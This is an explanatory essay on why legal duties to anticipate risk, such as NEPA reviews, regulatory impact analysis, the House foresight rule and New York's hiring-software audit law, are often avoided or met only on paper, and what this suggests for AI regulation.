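# Why legal duties to anticipate technology risk are often ignored, and what that means for AI

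## Legal duties to look ahead: what they demand and how they work

A duty to anticipate is a legal requirement to study and record possible harms or effects before they happen. An agency that wants to license a dam must first describe how the dam will affect the river. A regulator that wants to limit a pollutant must first estimate what the limit will cost and whom it will help. Ordinary safety law limits how much a factory may emit, but a duty to anticipate usually forbids nothing. It is meant to improve decisions by making people consider the consequences first.

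A legal duty to anticipate risk can lead to three outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. The responsible body may not do the work, either because it skips the assessment or because it arranges its affairs so that it owes none. It may comply only on paper, producing the required document without doing, or without using, the analysis that the document should contain. Or it may do the analysis and use it. Critics often conflate these outcomes when they complain that nobody heeds such duties.

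Paper compliance is hard to distinguish from real use of a forecast. An agency that reads a bleak forecast and approves the project anyway may have weighed the forecast honestly. Engineers who know that an assessment is coming may also move a road away from a wetland before the assessment is published, so the document describes a fairly harmless road and looks like a formality. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) that studies and officials credited environmental reviews with catching design problems that would have cost more to fix later. Nearly all of that evidence was qualitative, though, and agencies did not routinely track even what the reviews cost.

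Organisations can have their own reasons to avoid looking ahead. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) that an agency that does benefit-cost analysis risks finding problems it lacks the authority or political will to fix. If the analysis shows that another option is better than the one the administration wants, the agency's opponents can use that result against it.

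Some duties are also simply neglected, even at the centre of government. US agencies are supposed to contribute to a regular public agenda of the rules they plan to issue, which forecasts regulation rather than harm. According to *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, an update from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the spring 2025 edition came out months late, and the next two had not come out by mid-2026.

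### Where the duties come from

Environmental assessment as a general legal duty began with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA requires US federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. It also created the Council on Environmental Quality, a small advisory body in the White House. Most countries now have some version of the environmental assessment procedure.

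As early as 1977, President Jimmy Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding regulations for NEPA, partly to shorten environmental impact statements and focus agencies on real issues and alternatives. The Council describes this history in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the notice that finally abolished the regulations. It issued them in 1978, and they governed environmental review, in one version or another, until 2025.

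Regulatory impact analysis (RIA) applies the same idea to rules. In an RIA, an agency studies a problem, the possible responses, and the costs and benefits of its proposed rule. *Codifying the Cost-Benefit State*, by former White House officials Mannix and Dooling, traces the roots of RIA to 1902, when Congress had army engineers compare the benefits and costs of competing harbour works. President Nixon's White House began to review some draft regulations in the early 1970s, and President Ford asked for "inflation impact statements" in 1974.

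The modern form dates from 1981, when President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told agencies to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. The order gave central review to the President's budget office, where Congress had just created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). President Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which has a slightly softer test. The benefits must "justify" the costs, and the order acknowledges that some of both are hard to quantify. White House guidance says the purpose of regulatory analysis is "to anticipate and evaluate the likely consequences of rules", which is close to a definition of a duty to anticipate.

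NEPA is a statute, but the RIA system rests mostly on executive orders, which are instructions from the President to the agencies. Mannix and Dooling point out that Congress had never passed an overarching law on benefit-cost analysis. A president can therefore rewrite most of the RIA system without Congress's approval.

Legislatures have also placed looser duties on themselves or on governments to look ahead across whole fields of policy. In 1974, for example, the US House of Representatives instructed most of its committees to carry out futures research and forecasting. No permit or draft rule depends on the documents these duties require, so nothing stops if nobody produces them.

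### NEPA, step by step

NEPA sorts federal actions by how much harm they might do, and most need very little study. An agency can create a categorical exclusion by declaring in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant environmental effect. GAO's examples include snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. Before using an exclusion, the agency must still check for extraordinary circumstances in which the particular action might do significant damage.

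If no exclusion fits and the agency does not know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study done mainly to find out. If the agency concludes that the effects will not be significant, it issues a finding of no significant impact explaining why, and the review ends. Otherwise, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The agency can skip the assessment and prepare an EIS if significant effects are obvious from the start.

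Agencies rarely write a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The Council on Environmental Quality told GAO that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were environmental assessments and under 1% were EISs. These figures are estimates, because many agencies did not count their exclusions or environmental assessments.

The statute itself sets these levels of review, but much of the law around them has changed since January 2025. The Council withdrew its regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, which leaves each agency's own procedures as the main working rules, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. On 3 December 2026 President Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which amends NEPA and restricts lawsuits over reviews. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures under the act, according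 to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to dam a river on federal land to store irrigation water. It needs a permit from the agency that manages the land, so NEPA applies. If the dam needed no federal land, money or permission, NEPA would not apply.

The agency first checks its list of exclusions, which might include mending a fence but will not include a new dam. For a low weir, the agency might write an environmental assessment, find no significant impact and stop. This dam will flood a valley, so its effects are clearly significant, and the agency skips the preliminary study and announces that it will prepare an EIS. The company may pay the contractor who does the fieldwork, but the agency remains responsible for what the statement contains. GAO found that the Department of Energy's median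 contractor bill for an EIS was $1.4 million between 2003 and 2012.

The draft statement forecasts how much land the dam will flood, how it will affect the salmon, and how much less sediment will reach the farms downstream. It also compares feasible alternatives, perhaps a lower dam, or no dam and crops that need less water. Residents and fishing groups comment on the draft, as does the Environmental Protection Agency, which must refer the matter to the Council if it judges the project environmentally unsatisfactory. The permitting agency then does any further analysis needed, answers the substantive comments and publishes a final statement. The duty to invite public comment on a draft used to rest on the Council's regulations. The 2026 bill aimed, among other things, to write public comment into the statute, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026),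 an outline by a think tank that favoured the bill.

If the final statement predicts that the dam will wipe out the salmon run, the agency can still issue the permit. NEPA requires the agency to consider environmental effects but does not dictate the result. Some other law might still block the dam.

A fishing association that thinks the forecast is badly wrong can only challenge it in court, because no federal agency has the power to enforce NEPA. Before the December 2026 law, it had up to six years to sue. It now has 150 days, and it must have raised the issue during the comment period. If it wins, the court can only send the review back for correction, and construction may continue in the meantime. The short deadline may matter less than it seems. In a memo against the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) conceded that 150 days is ample for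 anyone who has followed a review, but still concluded that the new rules on lawsuits would make what remained of NEPA unenforceable.

The basic procedure does not require anyone to return to the river years later and compare what happened to the salmon with the forecast. Even if the permit requires monitoring, the forecast may never be checked against the results.

### Regulatory analysis, step by step

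A regulatory impact analysis (RIA) starts with a problem that an agency thinks it should regulate, such as a type of saw that keeps injuring people. The agency describes the problem and explains why it calls for a federal rule. It lists the alternatives, which might include a compulsory guard, a warning label, and no rule at all. It then estimates the costs and benefits of each, in money where it can. For the guard, these would include the cost to manufacturers and the number of injuries prevented. Finally, the agency decides whether the benefits of its preferred option justify the costs.

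If a rule is significant, the agency sends the draft and its analysis to OIRA. The most demanding requirements apply to economically significant rules, which include any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The same review covers the quality of the analysis and the rule's fit with the President's priorities, and OIRA may send the rule back for either reason. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* puts the time limit at 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The agency cannot publish the rule during the review, which gives OIRA leverage that no reviewer has over the dam.

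Executive Order 12866 is still in force, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows that the office was reviewing submissions under it in July 2026. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled a 2023 update of the guidance on methods, restoring the 2003 version (Circular A-4). He also ordered agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one. Executive Order 14215, issued the same year, extended OIRA review to regulators that had historically been independent of it, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) put that change into practice.

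### Six working parts

NEPA and RIA have different subjects and different legal footings, but both break down into the same six parts.

| Part | What it settles | NEPA | RIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which actions need an assessment | Major federal actions, unless an exclusion applies; the agency makes the first call | Significant rules, with fuller analysis for the largest |
| Forecast | What the assessor must predict | Environmental effects of the project and its alternatives | Costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives |
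| Review | Who examines the assessment before the decision | The public and the Environmental Protection Agency, by comment | OIRA, which can hold up the rule |
| Enforcement | Who can act if the assessment falls short | People who commented, through the courts | OIRA, and courts when someone challenges the finished rule |
| Effect on the decision | Whether the decision-maker must heed the findings | The agency must consider them and may approve anyway | The agency must conclude that benefits justify costs, as far as the statute behind the rule allows |
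| Follow-up | Whether anyone compares the forecast with events | No general step | Presidential orders call for reviews of existing rules, after OIRA has finished with the forecast |

A weakness in any one part of the duty tends to cause a distinct kind of failure. If the trigger is easy to avoid, assessments don't get done. If nobody competent reads the forecast, its author can be vague without consequence, and complying only on paper becomes the easiest option. If the decision-maker is free to ignore the study, even a careful, accurate one may still change nothing. Without follow-up, nobody learns whether the forecasts were good, so later ones are harder to improve.

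Strengthening one part can also distort another. The Supreme Court complained in 2025 that agencies afraid of lawsuits had been preparing ever longer environmental impact statements, and the Council on Environmental Quality quoted the passage with approval. If the Court is right, enforcement had been making the statements longer without necessarily making their forecasts better.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now have duties of the same kind. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require the largest developers to assess severe risks from their models and to document how they do it. The six parts carry over fairly directly. Both laws determine who must comply partly by how much computation was used to train a model, and the forecast covers dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. One difference is that the company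 that wants to sell the model writes the assessment itself, whereas in the dam case a public agency had to answer for the statement, whoever paid for the fieldwork.

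## Foresight duties that no one can enforce

On 8 October 1974, the US House of Representatives approved a package of changes to its committee system, including a single sentence that required most committees to study the future. The sentence took effect in January 1975 and, slightly reworded, is still in the House's rules. It led to a few years of real activity but very few forecasts.

### The 1974 House rule

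*Rules of the Committee on Government Operations* (1975) gives the original wording of the duty. Every House standing committee except Appropriations and Budget "shall on a continuing basis undertake future research and forecasting" on matters within its jurisdiction. Later accounts usually print "futures research", the term professional forecasters used for the systematic study of possible futures.

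The duty has no deadline or penalty, and it requires no document that anyone would be waiting to receive. A chair who wanted to comply would have to guess how far ahead to look. It would be almost impossible to catch a chair who ignored the duty, because any hearing about next year's problems could pass as forecasting. An outsider also could not go to court over the duty, whereas the fishing association could over the dam.

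The House kept the forecasting clause when it readopted its standing rules, with amendments, on 3 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. It is now clause 2(b)(1)(D) of Rule X in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*, and only Appropriations is exempt. Committees once had to "undertake" forecasting, but now they must "review and study" it, so a committee that reads other people's forecasts arguably complies. Individual committees have not added a stronger duty in their own rules either, judging by one with an obvious interest in technology. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) has nineteen rules, on matters from quorums to travel, and none is about forecasting.

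The House can write a tighter duty, and did so a few lines further down in Rule X. By 1 March of the first session of each Congress, nearly every committee must adopt an oversight plan at a public meeting. The plan must list, among other things, programmes that still receive money although their legal authorisation has lapsed. The plan goes to two named committees, one of which must report on all the plans to the House by 15 April.

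Donald Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, described the problems with that duty in a Wilson Center talk to congressional staff, *Congressional Oversight Rules the Road Less Traveled*. An earlier version also dated from the 1974 package, and the House dropped it in 1987 because staff had been submitting the same list of their committee's responsibilities each time. Requiring a document by a regular date had produced compliance only on paper. When the House revived the plans in 1995, it added a penalty by refusing to consider a committee's funding until the committee submitted its plan. It repealed the penalty four years later. The forecasting clause has never had even a temporary penalty.

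### What the rule produced

Some people in Congress did take the new rule seriously. In 1975 the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and committees, set up a Futures Research Group to coordinate the work. In July 1978 the journalist Lanouette reported in *National Journal* that the group's five analysts had a backlog of requests from more than half of all congressional offices. The group paired futurists with subject experts and drew up witness lists and questions for "foresight" hearings. Committees held these hearings on subjects including small business, ageing, water and the future number of secondary-school pupils. In 1977 the group also wrote the first "impact forecast" to appear in a committee's report on a bill. That bill was meant to encourage the generation of electricity alongside industrial steam.

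In 1976 a group of lawmakers founded the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, partly to help House committees carry out the rule. It put forecasters in touch with people who might use their work, but did no forecasting itself. It published a monthly newsletter and held dinners with speakers such as Margaret Mead and Alvin Toffler. It had 70 members by mid-1978 and later more than 100. Lanouette describes one dinner at which the head of the Congressional Budget Office summed up sixteen speakers' visions of the future and asked what Congress should do, after which the members left for a vote on spending.

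A few committee chairmen wanted forecasts only on topics they considered important, or kept the reports from their colleagues. The Clearinghouse's Anne Cheatham said that federal officials were afraid to tell Congress honestly what problems they expected, because Congress might tell them to fix those problems. Nearly five decades later, Lisa Robinson described much the same fear among regulators.

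The best test of the rule came in September 1980, when the Clearinghouse asked House committees to name the big issues they expected in the 1980s. Committees that had been forecasting continuously for five years should have had something on file, but according to the Wilson Center, obtaining and compiling their views took more than two years. The *Nashville Banner* printed a sample of subcommittees' replies in February 1983. Some look shrewd now, such as those about machines replacing people, threats to privacy from new communications technology, and the patenting of life forms. But the replies are mostly statements of concern without dates or quantities, so hardly any can be checked as predictions.

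Wolfensberger, speaking about two decades later, said he had still not seen a committee foresight report. That may be slightly unfair to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which was involved in two publications, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional foresight, history, recent experiences, and implementation strategies* (1983) and the Foresight Task Force's *Foresight in the private sector* (1983). But both titles are about how to practise foresight, and neither names a subject to forecast. Committees may still have thought about the future without writing reports. Because the rule requires no specific product, no one can calculate a compliance rate for it.

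Supporters tried and failed to get firmer duties into law. The Clearinghouse sponsored three bills, including one to create a permanent office in the executive branch to report on long-term trends, but none passed. A separate "sunrise" bill, pending in 1978, would have required committees to include an impact forecast in all legislation they sent to the House floor. This would have tied forecasting to a step that committees cannot skip, but the bill also failed.

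According to the Wilson Center, the Clearinghouse dissolved in January 1994, after new rules for such caucuses cut their staff costs and banned private donations and government grants. A participant's memoir, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), instead links its end to the Republicans winning control of Congress a year later. The Wilson Center's account is more specific, and if it is right, the Clearinghouse closed while the party that had written the foresight rule still ran the House.

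### Why the House never built on the rule

The political scientist G. Calvin Mackenzie reviewed a century of changes to how Congress works in *Congressional Reform in the Post-War Era* (2006), and found that members had reorganised it to tidy up its committees, to compete with the President and, above all, to redistribute power. The wish for better foresight had never driven a reform. The 1974 package fits this pattern well, since the fight was over which committees would control which subjects, and the forecasting sentence passed with the rest.

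Mackenzie's many reasons are not equally convincing. One is that urgent business crowds out everything else, which the interrupted dinner and the two-year wait for replies both support. Yet the same hurried Congress has kept up one kind of forecasting. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, produces economic outlooks and estimates of what proposed laws will cost. The National Academy of Public Administration memoir counts these among the foresight practices of the period, though nobody called them that. Members need the numbers for budget decisions they have to make anyway. Time pressure therefore seems to prevent only the forecasts that no pending decision depends on.

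Mackenzie also argues that closely divided Congresses avoid risk, but this doesn't explain why committees were already neglecting the rule in the late 1970s, when the Democrats had a large majority. By his own account, the narrow margins began only about fifteen years before he wrote in 2006. He also blames the reforms of the 1970s, which spread power more widely and made it harder to pass laws. But a committee with a willing chair and some staff can produce a forecast without the agreement needed to pass a law.

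Mackenzie adds that the public rarely agrees to sacrifices before a crisis, and that it distrusts Congress too much to be persuaded. Both points explain why Congress ignores warnings better than they explain why its committees don't produce any. They may still affect the committees indirectly, because a chair who doesn't expect Congress to act has little reason to commission the work.

His last and most useful argument is that foresight reforms succeed to the extent that they leave existing powers and procedures alone. The House rule disturbed nobody and passed, while the sunrise bill, which would have changed how every committee worked, failed. Unfortunately, this also means that the duties most likely to pass are the easiest to ignore.

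Elliot Richardson, a former cabinet secretary, put more weight on ideology in his foreword to *Foresight and National Decisions* (Grant, 1988), a book by a former official. He reasoned that people who disliked government intervention came to distrust foresight because it encourages planning, which invites intervention. That fits the Reagan administration's decision to abolish planning staffs across the civilian departments in 1981. It does less to explain why a Democratic House kept the rule but did not use it.

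Grant also describes an executive body that achieved little despite having a friendly chairman. The Global Issues Work Group, which first met in January 1982, was meant to improve the government's ability to forecast long-term global trends. It surveyed agencies about their forecasting, but the answers overwhelmed its staff, who never drew agreed conclusions from them. The group met twice in 1984, and no decision depended on its results.

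### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972, two years before the House rule, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and gave it a staff and a budget to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The act called it essential that Congress, "to the fullest extent possible", anticipate the consequences of technology and consider them when making policy.

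The debates over OTA in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* are largely about power, though the office looks at first like a reform driven by foresight and therefore a counterexample to Mackenzie. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by executive agencies' experts. Members wanted their own advisers, and they gave those advisers the duty to anticipate.

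OTA's design addressed several weaknesses of the House rule. A board of twelve members of Congress, split evenly between the chambers and the parties, governed the office. A committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study, so many reports had at least one reader who had asked for them. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for most of its last decade it had 143 authorised staff posts. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

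Many people found the reports balanced and authoritative, and the Congressional Research Service credits them with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects. Critics said that some reports were biased, that other bodies could do the same work, and that the reports took too long to keep pace with legislation. The complaint about speed is serious, because a report can't affect a vote that has already taken place.

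In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) during a wider drive to shrink government. Senator Connie Mack argued that OTA's information was already available elsewhere. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that plenty of people with agendas advise Congress, and worried that Congress would now have no way to sort through the advice.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. It still provides for an Office of Technology Assessment with a director and a board, but none of them exists. Ending the office's funding in 1995 broke no law, because the act did not require Congress to keep funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget included no money for it.

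Part of the work has moved to GAO. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a larger science office, which it planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. GAO has also had a Center for Strategic Foresight since 2018, according to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight* (2020). *Foresight* still concluded that Congress lagged behind the other branches and needed its own foresight office.

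### Duties with an owner and a timetable

Finland's parliament has kept a foresight duty going for three decades without any penalty for ignoring it. It set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made the committee permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on a long-term question, and the committee writes parliament's reply. The two-part report of 2017 and 2018 was about how work was changing. If a government sent no report, the committee's members would notice because they would have nothing to answer.

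Wales relies more on auditors. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to set well-being objectives and take account of long-term needs. Ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each election to the Welsh parliament, and did so in 2017 and 2021. The Auditor General for Wales must examine every body covered by the act at least once in each five-year cycle and report before the next election, and did so in 2020 and 2025. Both kinds of report have appeared on time, but their effect on decisions is still in doubt. The 2025 audit report, *No time to lose*, concluded that the act had influenced public bodies but was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended.

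The US government has been less reliable in meeting timetables set by law. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. Full assessments appeared in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2018 and 2023, all of them late, and the second came only after environmental groups won a court order. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers working on the sixth, which is due in late 2027.

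The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers AI without naming it, by listing threats from emerging technologies alongside dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency one year to assess the risks the next 30 years would bring. The research organisation RAND did the assessment for them and treated AI as one of the emerging technologies. It published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is a long interval for AI.

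These timetables did not guarantee that reports would be on time, but they made it possible to say when one was late, which is impossible under the House rule because it sets no deadlines.

### The AI duties that the US government set itself

Since 2019, presidents and Congress have also given federal agencies a growing list of tasks on AI. Some require agencies to anticipate risks, and others are ordinary management tasks, such as hiring. They are useful evidence because researchers and auditors have checked whether agencies carried them out.

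The Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho made the first systematic check of whether US agencies had met such duties in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They identified 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from President Trump's first term, then searched for public evidence that each had been carried out. They could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The method probably understates compliance overall, since an agency may do the work without publishing it, but agencies were legally required to publish the inventories, so those that didn't were in breach.

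GAO found similar gaps in December 2023 and recommended that twelve agencies fully implement AI requirements already in law, policy or guidance. The unfinished tasks included planning the yearly update of the inventories and setting out an agency's powers to regulate AI. The second task is a modest duty to anticipate, because an agency has to think about which uses of AI it may one day need to control.

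Results were much better within a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained over 100 requirements for agencies, many with short deadlines. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that were due by the end of March 2024. Agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June.

The two figures don't establish a rise from under 40% to 100%, because the studies differed in scope and access. GAO looked at a small selection of tasks with clear deliverables, and it could read agencies' documents and interview officials, whereas the Stanford team had only public information. Still, GAO's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies simply ignore such duties. Agencies did the work when an order named the task and the date and the White House that issued it was still paying attention.

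President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than a year after those 13 deadlines, and the White House budget office issued new memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. By July 2025, GAO had identified 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, orders and guidance, and ten oversight and advisory groups with some role in them. The count of 94 does not measure compliance. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reported in March 2026 that GAO had found the budget office's guidance did not fully address AI's privacy risks, so an agency could follow all of it and still miss some of those risks.

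## How organisations avoid having to assess

An organisation that concludes its project falls below the threshold for an assessment can usually skip the assessment without breaking any law. Under NEPA, the agency that wants to build or approve the project also decides whether it meets the threshold.

That agency has strong reasons to prefer a short review. *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2017) collects the available figures on cost and time. The Department of Energy paid a median of $65,000 for an environmental assessment, less than a twentieth of its median for a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Its assessments took 13 months on average, while the EISs that agencies across the government finished in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years.

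### Where NEPA reviews end

About 95% of NEPA reviews end at the first possible point, with a categorical exclusion, but the share varies widely between agencies. Agencies gave GAO the 2008 to 2012 figures below. The other figures, which Adelman and Glicksman cite, cover a single year of projects under the 2009 economic stimulus law.

| Agency | Reviews covered | Exclusions | Short assessments | Full statements |
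|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 9,060 reviews, 2008–2012 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, including supplements |
| Forest Service | 14,574 reviews, 2008–2012 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Forest Service | Stimulus projects | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Federal Highway Administration | Stimulus projects | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Army Corps of Engineers | Stimulus projects | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Bureau of Land Management | Stimulus projects | 41% | 54% | 5% |

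An agency that mostly resurfaces roads should use more exclusions than one that dredges harbours, so these percentages can't show which agencies are too lenient.

Nobody knows how many exclusions agencies use in a year. Adelman and Glicksman estimated about 43,500 by taking the roughly 435 draft and final EISs that agencies issued each year from 2008 to 2015 and applying the rule of thumb that EISs make up 1% of reviews. That estimate is probably far too low. The Council on Environmental Quality has put the number in the hundreds of thousands, and agencies reported roughly 158,000 in the stimulus data alone, most of them from the housing department and a rural development agency. If the Council is right, EISs may be closer to 0.1% of reviews than to 1%.

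GAO noted that agencies do not document every exclusion when they use it, and the Department of Energy does not track those it considers routine, such as personnel decisions.

Agencies also largely control the list of exclusions. The Bureau of Land Management widened its list in 2006, and the Forest Service followed in 2007, adding land-management plans and some oil and gas exploration and development. A project could therefore need a study one year and skip it the next, even though its effects on the land were the same. Congress has also created some exclusions, and agencies generally don't have to find that the activities these cover are harmless. Opponents file fewer than 15 district court cases a year against exclusions, so judges almost never review a doubtful one.

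Still, a low share of full statements mostly reflects how many small things the federal government does, and is not in itself evidence of evasion. An agency that puts up a thousand snow fences and one dam, and writes a full statement only for the dam, has a rate of about 0.1% and has done nothing wrong. Better evidence would be excluded projects that went on to do serious damage, or similar projects that one office studied and another excluded. Both are hard to look for without good records of exclusions.

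### Promising to keep the harm small

An agency can also avoid writing a full environmental impact statement by changing the project. Suppose an agency finds that a proposed low weir would kill 12% of the young salmon swimming to the sea, which it regards as significant. The company offers to build a bypass channel, and the agency predicts that this will cut the loss to 4%, which it regards as insignificant. The agency can then issue a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact instead of the full statement.

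The law professor Bradley Karkkainen (2002) saw both good and bad in this. In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, he argued that the EIS had accidentally become a "penalty default", an outcome unpleasant enough that people will change their behaviour to escape it. Agencies reduce the harm from their projects because that is cheaper than writing the full statement. The threat of an EIS may thus prevent more environmental harm than the EIS itself would, even though these cases look like avoidance in the statistics.

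The problem is that the agency avoids the assessment by predicting that the harm will not be significant. If the bypass works badly and 10% of the salmon die, the harm may be significant after all, but, as with the dam, nobody has to count the fish. Karkkainen concluded that the actual effects stay undisclosed and that nobody can be sure they remain below the threshold. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) added that agencies do not always carry out the measures they promise.

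The short route also gets less scrutiny. Under the regulations that applied until 2025, agencies had to invite public comment on a draft EIS but not on an environmental assessment, so a fishing association that knew the bypass design had failed on another river might never get a formal chance to tell the agency. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality confirmed that mitigated findings were legitimate, but asked agencies to set measurable standards for the promised measures and to provide for monitoring.

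Supporters of the system think these informal improvements are its main achievement. *Are the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Rules Immutable*, a defence of the Council's regulations, credits short assessments with improving tens of thousands of government actions, usually by avoiding or reducing harm. That is plausible and fits Karkkainen's account of the incentives. But the paperwork looks the same whether or not the promised mitigation works, so a count of assessments cannot show how often the improvement was real.

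### Five assessments among 11,414 rules

For a few years in the 1990s, US agencies avoided another duty almost completely. Executive Order 12612, which President Reagan issued in 1987, told agencies to consider how their rules would affect state governments. If a rule had sufficient "federalism implications", the agency had to write a federalism assessment covering the rule's costs to states and its effect on their ability to carry out their traditional functions. An official inside the agency decided whether the implications were sufficient.

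*Federalism* (Stevens 1999), a GAO statement to the Senate, reported on 11,414 final rules that agencies issued between April 1996 and December 1998. Agencies said they had written a federalism assessment for five of them. For another 3,016, they stated that the rule had no federalism implications, nearly always in boilerplate with little or no explanation. They did not mention the federalism order at all in the remaining 8,393. The Environmental Protection Agency did not mention it in any of the 1,914 rules it issued in this period.

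These totals somewhat overstate the neglect. The order did not require agencies to mention it when they published a rule, so some may have considered it without saying so. Many of the rules were also routine and would not have needed an assessment under any reading of the order.

The 117 major rules, which include those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, are a fairer test. Only one of them, a rule restricting the sale of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco to protect children, came with an assessment. Yet the agencies themselves had listed 37 of the 117 as affecting state and local governments, and they stated that 21 would override any conflicting state or local law. It is hard to see how a rule can override state law without having implications for federalism, though an agency could always reply that the implications were not "sufficient".

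GAO also asked groups representing state and local governments about the 116 major rules that had no assessment. Between them, the four groups that commented wanted assessments for 79 of the rules, and two or more agreed on 30. The groups had an interest in asking for more, so 30 is the safer figure, but it is still 30 times the number agencies produced. GAO then asked the three agencies with the most disputed rules about them. The agencies reported no further assessments. They generally replied that their rules fell below the trigger, and sometimes added that they had dealt with the states' concerns in other ways.

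Agencies risked little by giving this answer. The White House budget office was supposed to check that rules were consistent with the order. It told GAO that it considered the order during its ordinary reviews but had taken no specific action to implement it. The Department of Agriculture's guidance did not include criteria for deciding when a rule needed an assessment. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (ACIR) also blamed the failure of the assessments on weaknesses in the order's design and implementation. Three months after Stevens's statement, President Clinton issued a new federalism order, *Executive Order 13132* (1999).

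### New York's law on hiring software

New York City gave private companies a similar choice. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex and race and publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. The audit measures how the software treats different groups and isn't a forecast, but the duty to audit is triggered in much the same way as the duty to assess under NEPA.

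The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore lease the same program and only one would owe an audit, because its recruiters give the scores more weight, a difference nobody outside the companies can see.

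For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found, wrote to the employers, and ended up with audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

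The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have emailed their notices to candidates. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, as the law was only a few months old. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law or are exempt from it. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

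Some evidence suggests that employers avoided the law deliberately. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software. In a companion study, several auditing firms told interviewers that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

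Those clients may have been acting on sensible legal advice. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help a rejected candidate sue under other laws. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business said that many, if not most, tools on the market score below that. Employers with bad results probably chose not to publish them, but the published audits alone can't confirm this.

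One employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. This resembles Karkkainen's penalty default, since the employer changed its behaviour to avoid the assessment. It is unclear whether candidates benefited, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who presumably made the decisions instead.

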